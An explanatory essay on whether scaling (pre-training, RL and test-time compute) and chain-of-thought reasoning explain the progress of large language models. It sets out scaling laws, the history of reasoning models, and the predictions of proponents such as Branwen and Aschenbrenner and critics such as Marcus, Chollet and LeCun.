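# Do chain-of-thought reasoning and scaling explain the progress of large language models? The critics' predictions and the record

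## Chain of thought and the three kinds of scaling

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. From 2020 on, developers made these models much larger and trained them on far more text, and some researchers expected the gains to continue as long as computing power kept growing. Critics expected progress to stall, especially on problems that take several steps of reasoning. Developers then taught models to write out intermediate steps before answering, and models went on to solve many problems that critics had said they could not. Researchers still disagree about how much of this came from the written steps, how much came from computation, and what it implies for the future. They disagree partly because they use the same words differently, since "scaling" covers three separate ways of using more resources and "it will not scale" can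 mean at least four things.

### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, each about a word or part of one. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports 1.4 tokens per word in the web text used for training. In one run from input to output, called a forward pass, the network takes in the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Such models are called autoregressive because each token they write depends on all the text before it, including their own earlier output.

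The probabilities come from pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training. The model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters (its internal numbers, often billions of them) to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. This stage doesn't reward correct answers as such, so a model gets better at arithmetic only to the extent that arithmetic helps it predict text.

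*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows one model's replies to the same problem under two prompts. The problem asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. Each prompt opens with a solved example about tennis balls. When the example gave only the final number, the model answered 27. When the example also showed the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

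The same network, with the same parameters, produced both replies. But the wrong reply is about five tokens long, so the subtraction and the addition both had to happen within a handful of forward passes. The right reply is about forty tokens long, and each token has its own forward pass. Once the "3" is written, every later pass has it as input. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) had already described the underlying difficulty, which is that a network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of computation per pass, however hard the question is. The intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer are called its chain of thought.

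### Three things to scale

Pre-training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in pre-training. Kaplan and colleagues estimate it at about six operations per parameter per training token. Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters that DeepMind trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, therefore took about 6 × 10²³ operations. The developer does this computation once, before anybody uses the model.

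Reinforcement learning (RL) compute comes afterwards. The model attempts problems, an automatic check marks each attempt (often just by comparing the final answer with the known one), and training makes the model more likely to write the kind of text that led to success. A language model trained this way to write long chains of thought before answering is a reasoning model, and the model it started from is its base model. Here too, the developer spends the compute once per model, but longer chains require more of it because the model has to write out every attempt token by token.

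Test-time compute is the computation spent on answering a question, and increasing it is also called inference scaling. A model can write a longer chain, or make many attempts and have something else select among them. The harness, the software that manages a model's memory, tools and attempts, often determines how much test-time compute is used. Whoever runs the model pays for this computation on every use, and usually charges the customer by the token. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that a forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ for a model of Chinchilla's size. A five-token answer therefore takes 7 × 10¹¹ operations, and a chain of 10,000 tokens requires 2,000 times as many.

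That is still tiny compared with the training run. By the same figures, and leaving aside the extra compute needed to handle long texts, Chinchilla would have to write 4.2 trillion tokens, three for every token of its training data, before answering had used as much compute as pre-training. But a model's pre-training is done once for all its users, while a gain from longer thinking requires extra compute for every question.

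The three budgets also affect one another. RL teaches a model to use a long chain, and a smaller model needs less compute for each token of that chain, so dividing the credit for a result among the three budgets is harder than their definitions suggest.

### What the pre-training laws predict

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, data or compute. The error is measured as the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, averaged over a long text. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of 0. A model that gave equal probability to each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary of Kaplan and colleagues would have a loss of 10.8.

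Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell as a power law in each of three quantities (parameters, data and compute), provided the other two were not the bottleneck. The loss is proportional to 1/N^0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling N multiplies the loss by 0.95. The exponents for data and compute are 0.095 and 0.050. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and it hardly mattered whether the network was deep or wide.

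Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, revised the advice that followed from this. Given ten times the compute, the earlier law favoured a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in step, by about 3.2 times each. They blamed the discrepancy partly on a detail of method: Kaplan and colleagues had used one learning-rate schedule (the plan for how far each update moves the parameters) for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. Their formula for a model with N parameters and D training tokens is:

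L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E, the loss of an ideal predictor, is above zero because no predictor can know which word a writer will choose. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is that added by finite data.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed Hoffmann and colleagues' data from a chart and found that the published constants fit it badly, because they had been rounded and the fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their own fit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. It implies that the best use of compute is about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used to train Chinchilla, whereas the original constants implied about 70. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the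 ratio of 20 holds even if the parameter counts are off by up to 15%, so Hoffmann and colleagues' revision looks solid despite the errors in its first published constants.

We can use the refitted constants to compare Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters that was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The two models took roughly the same compute to train.

- Gopher: 1.817 + 0.050 + 0.132, or 2.00
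- Chinchilla: 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075, or 1.97

Gopher's shortage of data raises its predicted loss more than its size lowers it. Using ten times Chinchilla's compute, split evenly between model size and data, brings the predicted loss to 1.92, and another tenfold increase brings it to 1.89. Each step removes about a third of the remaining loss above the floor.

These numbers are small, and it is not obvious what they mean for someone using the model. A loss of 1.97 means the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 14% (as a geometric mean), and a hundredfold increase in compute would raise that to about 15%. Chinchilla has a predicted loss only 1.3% below Gopher's, but it scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects, which Hoffmann and colleagues report as an improvement of more than 7% over Gopher.

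The law predicts average next-token error, not success at a task. The average covers every token, but success can depend on a single one. In the wrong reply to the apple problem, only the "27" is wrong. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would improve performance on useful tasks, and thought that a smooth decline might hide what look like sudden changes in ability. Two years later, Wei and colleagues wrote that larger models alone had not been enough for arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic reasoning. In 2022 it was therefore possible to predict the fall in loss correctly and still be pessimistic about reasoning.

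The law also has no term for RL or test-time compute. It is an observed regularity without an agreed explanation, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still treats why loss follows a power law as an open question.

### How to read a logarithmic axis

Charts of AI progress usually put compute on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples (1, 10, 100) rather than equal amounts (1, 2, 3), because on an ordinary axis all but the largest models would be crowded against the left edge.

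Suppose a model scores 40% with one unit of compute, 50% with ten and 60% with a hundred. With compute on a logarithmic axis, these points form a straight line, which looks like steady progress. But the first ten-point gain takes nine extra units of compute, and the second takes ninety. Such returns are called log-linear because each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of percentage points. Both optimists and pessimists can cite such a chart, since the line does not bend but each further gain requires much more compute.

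When both axes are logarithmic, a pure power law is a straight line whose slope is the exponent. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues flattens on such a chart as the loss nears E, so this flattening does not mean the law has broken down. When the horizontal axis shows calendar time and only the vertical axis is logarithmic, a straight line means a constant doubling time. Researchers often plot time horizons this way. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

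### From forum posts to reasoning models

Neural networks were writing out their working before large language models existed; Wei and colleagues cite a 2017 system that learned to do so from scratch. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, needed only a prompt to do this, and ordinary users noticed. The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, a list of links on the website of the pseudonymous writer Gwern, includes threads from that year on the forum 4chan, where players of the text game AI Dungeon got GPT-3 to do arithmetic through a fictional character's inner monologue. It also lists a user called blixt, who had the model add an internal monologue in parentheses.

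At the end of 2021 Nye and colleagues trained language models on text that included the intermediate steps of each calculation, which they called a scratchpad. For 29 + 57, the scratchpad shows that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry and that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and the answer, 86, follows. They trained the models on numbers of up to eight digits and tested them on numbers of nine and ten digits. Such problems are out of distribution, meaning unlike the examples in training. Models without a scratchpad failed on them completely, and models with one did better the larger they were.

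In January 2022 Wei and colleagues showed that a prompt with eight worked examples could raise scores on math word problems without further training, though only in models of about 100 billion parameters. Within months other researchers dropped the examples and added "Let's think step by step" to the end of the question. According to the survey *Augmented Language Models* (2023), this also worked, but less well. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) records that explicit requests for reasoning steps later replaced the worked examples.

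Until then, a model usually produced a chain of thought only when a user asked for one. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model whose accuracy rose with both RL compute and test-time compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, which performed comparably at lower cost, and a month later OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as its last model without a chain of thought. The reasoning models of 2026 also use test-time compute in parallel. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, released in January, divides a task among 100 sub-agents, and K2.6, released in April, divides it among 300.

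### Four meanings of "it will not scale"

The phrase can mean that the loss stops falling. This meaning is the easiest to check, because anyone with the training records can compare the measured loss with the fitted curve. Kaplan and colleagues expected their trends to level off, and calculated that their formulas would start to contradict one another at about 10,000 petaflop-days of compute, give or take a factor of ten (one petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations). Gopher's training run already used about 6,700 petaflop-days. But the contradiction arose because their recipe gave the models so little new data, and scaling model size and data equally largely removes it. A shortage of good text could still end the trend, but that would not be a flaw in the method.

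The claim that scaling will stop working can mean that scores on some class of problems stop improving even though the loss keeps falling. Such a claim needs to name the tasks and the kind of scaling. For example, someone who said in 2021 that larger models would not solve word problems might have been right about models that answer directly, but wrong about the same models when they can write out their reasoning first.

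It can mean that costs become prohibitive. Log-linear returns make this a serious possibility even if the curves never flatten, because each equal gain takes ten times as much computation as the last. How soon this happens depends on the price of computation and on how much more efficient the methods become, neither of which appears in a chart of scores against compute.

It can also mean that the approach never reaches human-level generality. On this view, models may keep improving indefinitely on problems that resemble their training or that a program can check, and still fail on new problems that a person could handle. People who hold this view often recommend a different design, such as a neurosymbolic system, which combines a neural network with explicit rules, code or search. The claim is hard to tie to a date and hard to refute. A solved benchmark is evidence against it only to the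 extent that the benchmark was unfamiliar to the model, and a critic can hold it while accepting that the loss is still falling and that the bills are affordable.

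## The case that scale and step-by-step reasoning explain the progress

The people who expected language models to keep improving saw no need for a different design. Their argument makes three claims. First, over the long run, general methods that use a lot of computation beat methods built on human knowledge of the problem. Second, a network that learns to predict enough text has to learn reusable skills. Third, writing out steps and training with reinforcement learning let the model apply those skills to longer problems. Different authors made these claims, and someone can accept the first without the second.

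### Chess, Go and speech

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a computer scientist best known for his work on reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective "by a large margin". He argued that the available computation hardly changes during a typical research project, so researchers improve a program by building in what people know about chess or speech. Over a somewhat longer period, computation becomes far cheaper, but the built-in knowledge tends to make the program too complicated to benefit from it.

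He gives four cases. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, except that learning from self-play also mattered. In a speech-recognition competition of the 1970s, statistical models beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks displaced hand-designed features.

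Sutton picked these cases after the winners were known, and he did not look for fields where built-in knowledge had kept its advantage. Even in his vision example, the winning networks still used convolution, a built-in assumption that the same pattern can appear anywhere in an image.

It is also unclear how the lesson applies to language models, which Sutton does not mention. He names two methods that seem to scale without limit, learning and search. Pre-training is learning, and a model that tries many chains of thought on one question is doing something like search. But Sutton wanted agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a model that imitates human writing contains a great deal that people have discovered. RL fits his lesson better than pre-training does, because the model finds out for itself what works.

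### What a predictor has to learn

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token. Branwen (2020), in *The scaling hypothesis*, took this as a sign that neural networks acquire new abilities as they absorb more data and compute. (This is the Gwern whose website lists the early chain-of-thought experiments.)

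Branwen traces a model's error through training, in bits per character, to explain why prediction should teach it skills. A blind guess among 256 possible characters has an error of 8 bits, and each one-bit reduction doubles the probability the model gives the right character. By his illustrative figures, learning letter frequencies lowers the error to about 5 bits, learning spelling lowers it to between 3 and 4, and learning which words go together lowers it to below 3. The model's sentences begin to make sense at about 2 bits, and people's error is about 0.7.

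Branwen concluded that the last, tiny reductions in a language model's loss demand the most intelligence. Suppose a text says that Janelle ate some ice cream "because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that guesses between "he" and "she" at random loses one bit on that word, or less than 0.02 bits per character over the whole sentence. But once a model has learned everything easy, it can improve only by getting pronouns right, then by remembering which characters are dead, and then by knowing what a freezer does to ice cream. If Branwen is right, it is less puzzling that Chinchilla had clearly better test scores than Gopher when its loss was only slightly lower.

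A network might memorise its training text instead of learning general procedures. Branwen argues that memorising eventually becomes the less efficient option. A network can perhaps store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take up, but there are 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers alone. With enough varied examples, learning to add takes less space than memorising the sums.

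GPT-3's ability to learn from its prompt supports Branwen's view, since nobody had designed it in. But Nye and colleagues' models without a scratchpad failed on sums longer than those in their training, so they had not learned a general method for addition.

Branwen acknowledged that the subtle lessons might require more text than exists or impossibly large models, or that the architecture might be incapable of abstraction and stop improving. He had expected the returns to fade at around 100 billion parameters. He knew of nobody who had quantitatively predicted that GPT-3's abilities would appear when they did, or who could say what a larger model would learn. The argument gives a reason to expect new skills as the loss falls, but not a way to predict which skills will appear or when.

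### From skills to long problems

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, centred his case on the third step. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) compares how developers had long used language models to making a person answer a hard maths problem with the first thing that comes to mind. He argues that this made the models much worse at maths than they could have been. He calls removing such handicaps "unhobbling", which includes chain of thought, training on human ratings of answers, tools, longer inputs, and software that has a model plan, propose solutions and criticise them. He estimates that chain of thought helps with maths and reasoning problems as much as increasing training compute more than tenfold.

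His strongest evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, because every version tested had the same pre-training. On METR's set of agentic tasks (those where the model uses tools over many steps), the GPT-4 base model succeeded 5% of the time. The version OpenAI released scored 20%, and improvements to post-training, tools and software raised this to nearly 40%. So a large part of the improvement on these tasks came after pre-training, though a much weaker base model might not have gained as much.

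Aschenbrenner thought longer reasoning could bring much larger gains. He estimated that GPT-4 could use only hundreds of tokens of reasoning coherently. A person thinking at 100 tokens a minute would get through that many in a few minutes, while millions of tokens would take months. To estimate how much the extra reasoning would help, he used a 2021 experiment on the board game Hex, in which about 16 times more test-time compute made up for ten times less training compute. If language models behaved similarly, 10,000 times more test-time compute would be equivalent to roughly 1,000 times more pre-training compute, an increase he compared to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

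Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can check whether a longer search led to a better move. Many problems that people give language models can't be checked this way, and on those a longer chain of thought may only elaborate an early mistake.

### Strong and weak versions

According to the strong version of the scaling hypothesis, pre-training a large enough network on enough data is sufficient on its own. According to the weak version, compute is the main driver of progress, used in whatever way works best at the time. The weak version is much easier to defend, and people in this debate often switch between the two without noticing.

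Branwen came closest to the strong version. He defined it as the view that if researchers simply train larger and larger networks, "ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally". (He used "weak scaling hypothesis" for something different, DeepMind's supposed plan to find the right algorithm for each part of the brain and then scale the parts.) In an extrapolation he called irresponsible, he calculated that a model would need 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute to predict text as well as a person. The strong version could fail on its own terms only at that scale. Aschenbrenner cites estimates that GPT-4 used about 27 to 130 times GPT-3's compute, which left developers more than a factor of 10,000 short, and they turned to reasoning models long before closing that gap.

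Even Branwen did not expect language models to rely on pre-training alone. In the same essay, he imagined a much larger pre-trained model as the backbone of an agent that would learn by RL on thousands of tasks, including coding. He also wrote that OpenAI planned to run simple RL algorithms on top of large, simple networks. Showing that pre-training is insufficient therefore refutes a position that Branwen, its best-known proponent, held only with qualifications.

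Aschenbrenner held the weak version outright, writing that training ever larger models on scraped text would reach a plateau "without something new" because developers were running out of text. The Go program AlphaGo had first imitated human games and then improved by playing against itself, and he thought language models needed an equivalent of that second stage. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also guessed that the shortage would not block progress. In a podcast interview that Aschenbrenner quotes, he said, "There's just many different ways to do it".

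### What they wrote before reasoning models existed

At least two supporters of the weak version wrote about RL and test-time compute before both had worked. The weak version would be unimpressive if its supporters had added them only afterward.

On 6 August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, posted *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story of AI's next five years. In the entry for 2024, a forward pass is a "snap judgment", and some systems have each pass write "notes-to-self for the next one". The results disappoint because the text tends to drift into gibberish. In the entry for 2025, developers have lost interest in making models bigger: "What's cool is making them run longer, in bureaucracies of various designs". These bureaucracies are programs made up of many calls to models, and developers have begun to train whole bureaucracies by reinforcement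 learning.

In the interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo explained that "notes to self" was his name for what became chain of thought. He also said he had been lucky with the exact years but wrong about the training. He had expected developers to train these systems on games such as Diplomacy, but they used problems in maths, coding and web research.

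Players of AI Dungeon had already discovered chain-of-thought reasoning. Kokotajlo added a date and the claim that running models for longer would replace making them larger as the main line of work. If anything, he was too pessimistic about 2024, when OpenAI released its preview of o1.

In June 2024, three months before that preview, Aschenbrenner came closer to the mechanism. He wrote that "perhaps a small amount of RL helps a model learn to error correct", make plans and search over possible solutions. The forecast is less impressive than it seems, because he had recently worked at OpenAI and noted himself that people were already trying to make models think before they answer. Still, he committed in print to a specific source of progress, thinking before answering, and a specific way to achieve it, a small amount of RL. A reader could have checked both.

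### Could any result refute the weak version?

If pre-training slows down, proponents of the weak version can point to RL. If RL slows down, they can point to test-time compute, and after that perhaps to some channel nobody has named yet. If they can always add another channel, the thesis may be unfalsifiable, meaning no possible result would count against it.

Aschenbrenner's accounting makes this worse because it converts better algorithms into "effective compute", the extra computation that would have brought the same gain, and treats unhobbling in roughly the same way. A clever human idea therefore counts as scaling, even though he concedes that algorithmic progress of all kinds may account for most of the recent gains. He classes a tool that runs code for the model as unhobbling, but a supporter of neurosymbolic systems could reasonably claim it as a success for their approach. He also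 remarks that finding a steady trend in benchmark scores is usually "just a matter of finding the right log-log graph", which won't reassure anyone who suspects that the trends depend on the choice of graph.

In 2020 Branwen asked the critics of scaling, "What specific task, what specific number, would convince you otherwise?" The question is fair, and proponents should have to answer it too.

Proponents have a partial answer. Sutton's claim that general methods will beat built-in knowledge could have proved false. Proponents also named the later channels, RL and test-time compute, in advance, and either could have failed. Test-time compute might have produced only the gibberish described in Kokotajlo's 2024 entry. Instead, o1's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose at a constant rate with the logarithm of test-time compute, as *Implications of the inference scaling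 paradigm for AI safety* recounts. This defence works for these two channels, but it would not work for a new one that proponents began to mention only after both had stalled.

Sutton would be wrong if a system with a lot of built-in knowledge overtook the general models across many fields and stayed ahead as both received more compute. Branwen's account of prediction would be in doubt if the loss kept falling over several more orders of magnitude of compute but no new skills appeared.

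Aschenbrenner expected AGI, meaning a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher, by 2027. He said his error bars were large and that unhobbling might end with "merely expert chatbots", so a miss in 2027 would be only weak evidence against his view. He also wrote that if the current growth in compute does not lead to AGI within five to ten years, AGI may be a long way off, because spending cannot keep growing at this pace once a single computing cluster costs hundreds of billions of dollars. The period from 2029 to 2034 is therefore a better test of his view.

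An earlier test is how far the skills carry over to other domains. *A Bear Case*, a sceptical forecast from before the release of GPT-5, predicts that RL and test-time compute will not "meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification". On this view, RL makes models reliable in the settings where they trained, but they fail elsewhere. Proponents need this prediction to be wrong, because much of the work they expect models to take over has no automatic check. If another hundredfold increase in both kinds of compute brought large gains in maths and code but almost none in tasks such as giving legal advice or choosing research questions, the weak version would have failed for the latter tasks, even if maths performance stayed on trend.

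## What the critics predicted, and their reasons

Most of the well-known critics of language models said that making the models larger would not be enough for something they cared about, such as planning, understanding or general intelligence. They gave quite different reasons, and they never said that progress would stop. Few of them named a task that a model would fail at, and even fewer gave a date.

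### Problems unlike the training data

Two years before GPT-3, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, listed ten weaknesses of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) in *Deep Learning* (2018). He wrote that it "may well be approaching a wall". He argued, among other things, that it needed too much data, carried little over from one task to the next and could not tell causes from correlations. Nine of his ten headings contain the words "thus far", so those criticisms describe the technique as it stood in 2018 and leave open what it might do later.

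Marcus traced many of these weaknesses to one cause: networks do well on cases that lie between their training examples and badly on cases outside them. In 1997 he had trained small networks to copy a number from input to output, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks then copied some even numbers they had never seen, but failed on all the odd ones. Given 15 (1111 in binary), for example, a network answered 14 (1110). It got every digit right except the last, which had been 0 in every training example. A person would have guessed that the rule was to copy the input. Marcus thought people can do this because they reason with variables, like the x in an equation, which can stand for any number.

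Those networks were tiny, but he had newer examples. A program that had mastered the video game Breakout failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle. When other researchers added an irrelevant sentence to the passages in a reading test, the average accuracy of 16 models fell from 75% to 36%. These results are good evidence that the networks of 2017 generalised poorly. They are weaker evidence about much larger networks trained on far more varied text, because Branwen argued that enough variety makes a general procedure easier to learn than a list of cases.

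In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, shared the worry about unfamiliar problems but thought researchers were measuring the wrong thing. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it has had. By this definition, a chess program can play superbly without being intelligent, because its developers can make it as skilled as they like by adding training data.

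Chollet built a test called ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, to measure learning itself. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. All 1,000 puzzles are different, and they require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Chollet wrote that no existing machine-learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to tackle ARC. He expected that a program that solved it at a human level could learn a wide range of other tasks from a few demonstrations. But he called such claims "highly speculative" and warned that ARC might be solvable by shortcuts he had not foreseen.

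Chollet applied the argument to language models in a June 2024 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, titled *Francois Chollet*. He described a language model as a huge store of solution templates. Patel offered a school maths problem: in a class of 30, a fifth of the students are 12, a third are 13 and a tenth are 11, so how many are some other age? (The answer is 11.) Chollet replied that a model can solve this by fetching a memorised template and filling in the numbers, but that assembling a new template on the spot is much harder. In his view, a larger model is more skilled and useful, but it is no better at assembling new templates and no more intelligent.

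As a counterexample, Patel cited Google's report that Gemini 1.5 could translate a language with fewer than 200 speakers when given a dictionary and a grammar book. The language was not in the training data, so it is hard to see which template the model could have retrieved. Chollet said he would change his mind after "a critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted to a truly novel task. He gave no number, and outsiders can't easily tell what is novel to a model if they don't know what it was trained on.

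Chollet and Patel also discussed an entry by Jack Cole, whose small language model had scored 35% on ARC. Cole had trained it on millions of generated puzzles and then had it train briefly on each test puzzle before answering. Chollet said that without the training on test puzzles, such a model would score 1% or 2%. Patel pointed out that many supporters of scaling also expected models to need some way of adapting while they work, and regarded it as a fairly simple addition to a large model. Chollet answered, "It is everything." So the two sides could expect the same improvement and still disagree about whether to call it scaling.

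### Learning from text alone

Other critics blamed the training material. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, because meaning connects words to something outside language. They imagined an octopus that taps the cable between two people stranded on separate islands, learns how each tends to reply, and then takes one person's place in the conversation. The octopus manages the small talk, but when a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it cannot help because it has never come across a bear or a stick. In *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers summarises their view as the claim that language models lack sensory grounding and don't have meaning or understanding.

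The octopus story implies that a model will fail when someone needs practical help with an unfamiliar situation, which is a prediction of sorts. But a model that gave excellent advice about bears would not settle the matter, because Bender and Koller could still say that it had no idea what a bear was.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, also thinks text is not enough. At a public debate held by the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness in March 2023, he argued that language models need sensory grounding, and Chalmers argued that they don't. LeCun is more concerned than Bender and Koller with what machines can do. In his slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) notes that any 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours and that any house cat can plan complex actions. He thinks machines can't match this because they lack an adequate world model,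 which would predict what will happen next, including the effects of the system's own actions. Planning requires such predictions because it involves comparing the likely results of several actions before choosing one.

He also objects to language models generating text one token at a time. In 2023 he began calling these autoregressive models "doomed", and he used the word again in the Harvard slides. He argues that every token has some chance of making the answer wrong, so the probability that the whole answer is correct falls exponentially with its length. Better training can lower the chance of an error, but in his view only a different design can remove the problem. He repeated the claim at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, and added that such models cannot be made factual or non-toxic.

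LeCun (2023) made his most specific claim about scaling in an October post, where he wrote that the models' very limited reasoning and planning "will not be fixed by making them bigger and training them on more data". The post doesn't mention reinforcement learning or test-time compute, so someone could agree with all of it and still expect reasoning models to plan well.

Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, made the narrower and easier-to-test claim that language models cannot plan on their own or reliably check their own plans. In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024), he and his colleagues extended this criticism to chain of thought. They argued that models don't learn a general procedure from worked examples, because the benefit faded once the problems were larger than the examples. This challenges the explanation that Wei and colleagues' results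 seemed to support, but it concerns models prompted with examples, not models trained by RL to reason at length.

### Word prediction as a measure of progress

Marcus's 2018 article predates the scaling laws for large language models. He responded to those laws in March 2022 in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay for the magazine Nautilus. He wrote that researchers might already be running into the limits of scaling, and were "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns".

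He argued that Kaplan and colleagues had measured how well a model predicts words, not how well it comprehends them. He also compared their scaling laws to Moore's law, a trend in computer chips that held for decades and then arguably began to slow. He cited research from DeepMind and others on models larger than GPT-3, which he read as evidence that scaling had begun to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

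The research on larger models is his best evidence, because it shows what happened when developers increased the scale. His anecdotes about GPT-3 are less useful. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave the model a story about a thirsty person with a cold who had poured a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die. The mistake is striking, but it is weak evidence about later models. The point about comprehension is a good reason to doubt that a lower loss guarantees better reasoning, but not a reason to think that reasoning will stop improving.

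Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a similar argument two years later in *AI scaling myths* (2024). They accepted that larger models had become more capable, but pointed out that no scaling law predicts when a new ability will appear. They also saw signs that developers were running out of good training text, and that customers' demand for cheaper models was pushing model sizes down. They put the chance that scaling alone would lead to AGI at virtually zero.

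Chollet distrusts test scores as well as the loss. He told Patel that the benchmarks used for language models all reward memorisation, including GSM8K, a set of school maths problems on which models already scored 95%. In a talk summarised in *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, he argued that models seem to improve in some of their weak areas only because human annotators patch the failures, slow work that must be repeated for each new weakness. If he is right, higher scores on familiar tests are very weak evidence of intelligence, and optimists have few ways to prove him wrong.

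### What they would build instead

The critics agree that something is missing but disagree about what. Marcus wants neurosymbolic systems, in which neural networks handle perception and explicit rules handle inference. A rule such as x = y + 2 works for every value of y, however different from the earlier examples. His copying networks could not do this. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus call the field a "broad church" because neural networks and rules can be combined in many ways.

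In Nautilus he supported this with the NetHack Challenge of 2021, a competition to play a game whose dungeon is different every time. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one. He also counts the Go program AlphaGo as a hybrid, because it combined neural networks with tree search, a symbolic technique from the 1950s.

But Sutton used Go to argue for the opposite conclusion. He counts search among the methods that scale, so he sees AlphaGo's tree search as a success for scaling. Both descriptions are accurate, so the success of a hybrid can't show whether Marcus or Sutton is right unless they first agree on how much of that success came from knowledge that people built in.

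In 2019 Chollet outlined a system that would solve ARC puzzles by searching for programs. Its developers would first write a small programming language by hand, including concepts such as objects and symmetry. The system would combine these concepts into programs that turn each example's first grid into its second, rank the programs, for instance by simplicity, and use the best three to answer the puzzle. This approach is closer to Marcus's than to LeCun's, because people supply the basic concepts and the solution is an explicit program.

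In *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence*, LeCun (2022) proposed a system that would learn nearly everything, largely by observing the world. Every module is differentiable, which means that small changes to its settings change its output smoothly, so training can adjust the whole system as it would an ordinary neural network. An if-then rule can't be adjusted this way because it either applies or it doesn't. The system would predict an abstract description of what comes next instead of every word or pixel.

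The design was a long way from a working machine. LeCun told ZDNET, in *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, that describing it was like explaining the basic principles of rockets without the details of how to build one. He now works on world models at his own company, AMI Labs. In an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, he called language models "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" (The Brown Daily Herald, *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field*, 2026).

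Marcus had objected to this approach in 2018. He thought it was useful to train a system to predict the next frame of a video, but expected the result to need as much data as before and still lack explicit variables. He and LeCun later argued publicly about symbols. When LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning published an essay on them, Marcus replied in Noema, in *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, that they seemed to reject hybrids at the beginning and accept them by the end. He could make sense of this only if they didn't count a system as a hybrid when it had learned to manipulate symbols. Marcus thinks whether a system uses symbols is a separate question from how it came to use them. He later welcomed what he saw as LeCun's change of heart in a post titled *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams*.

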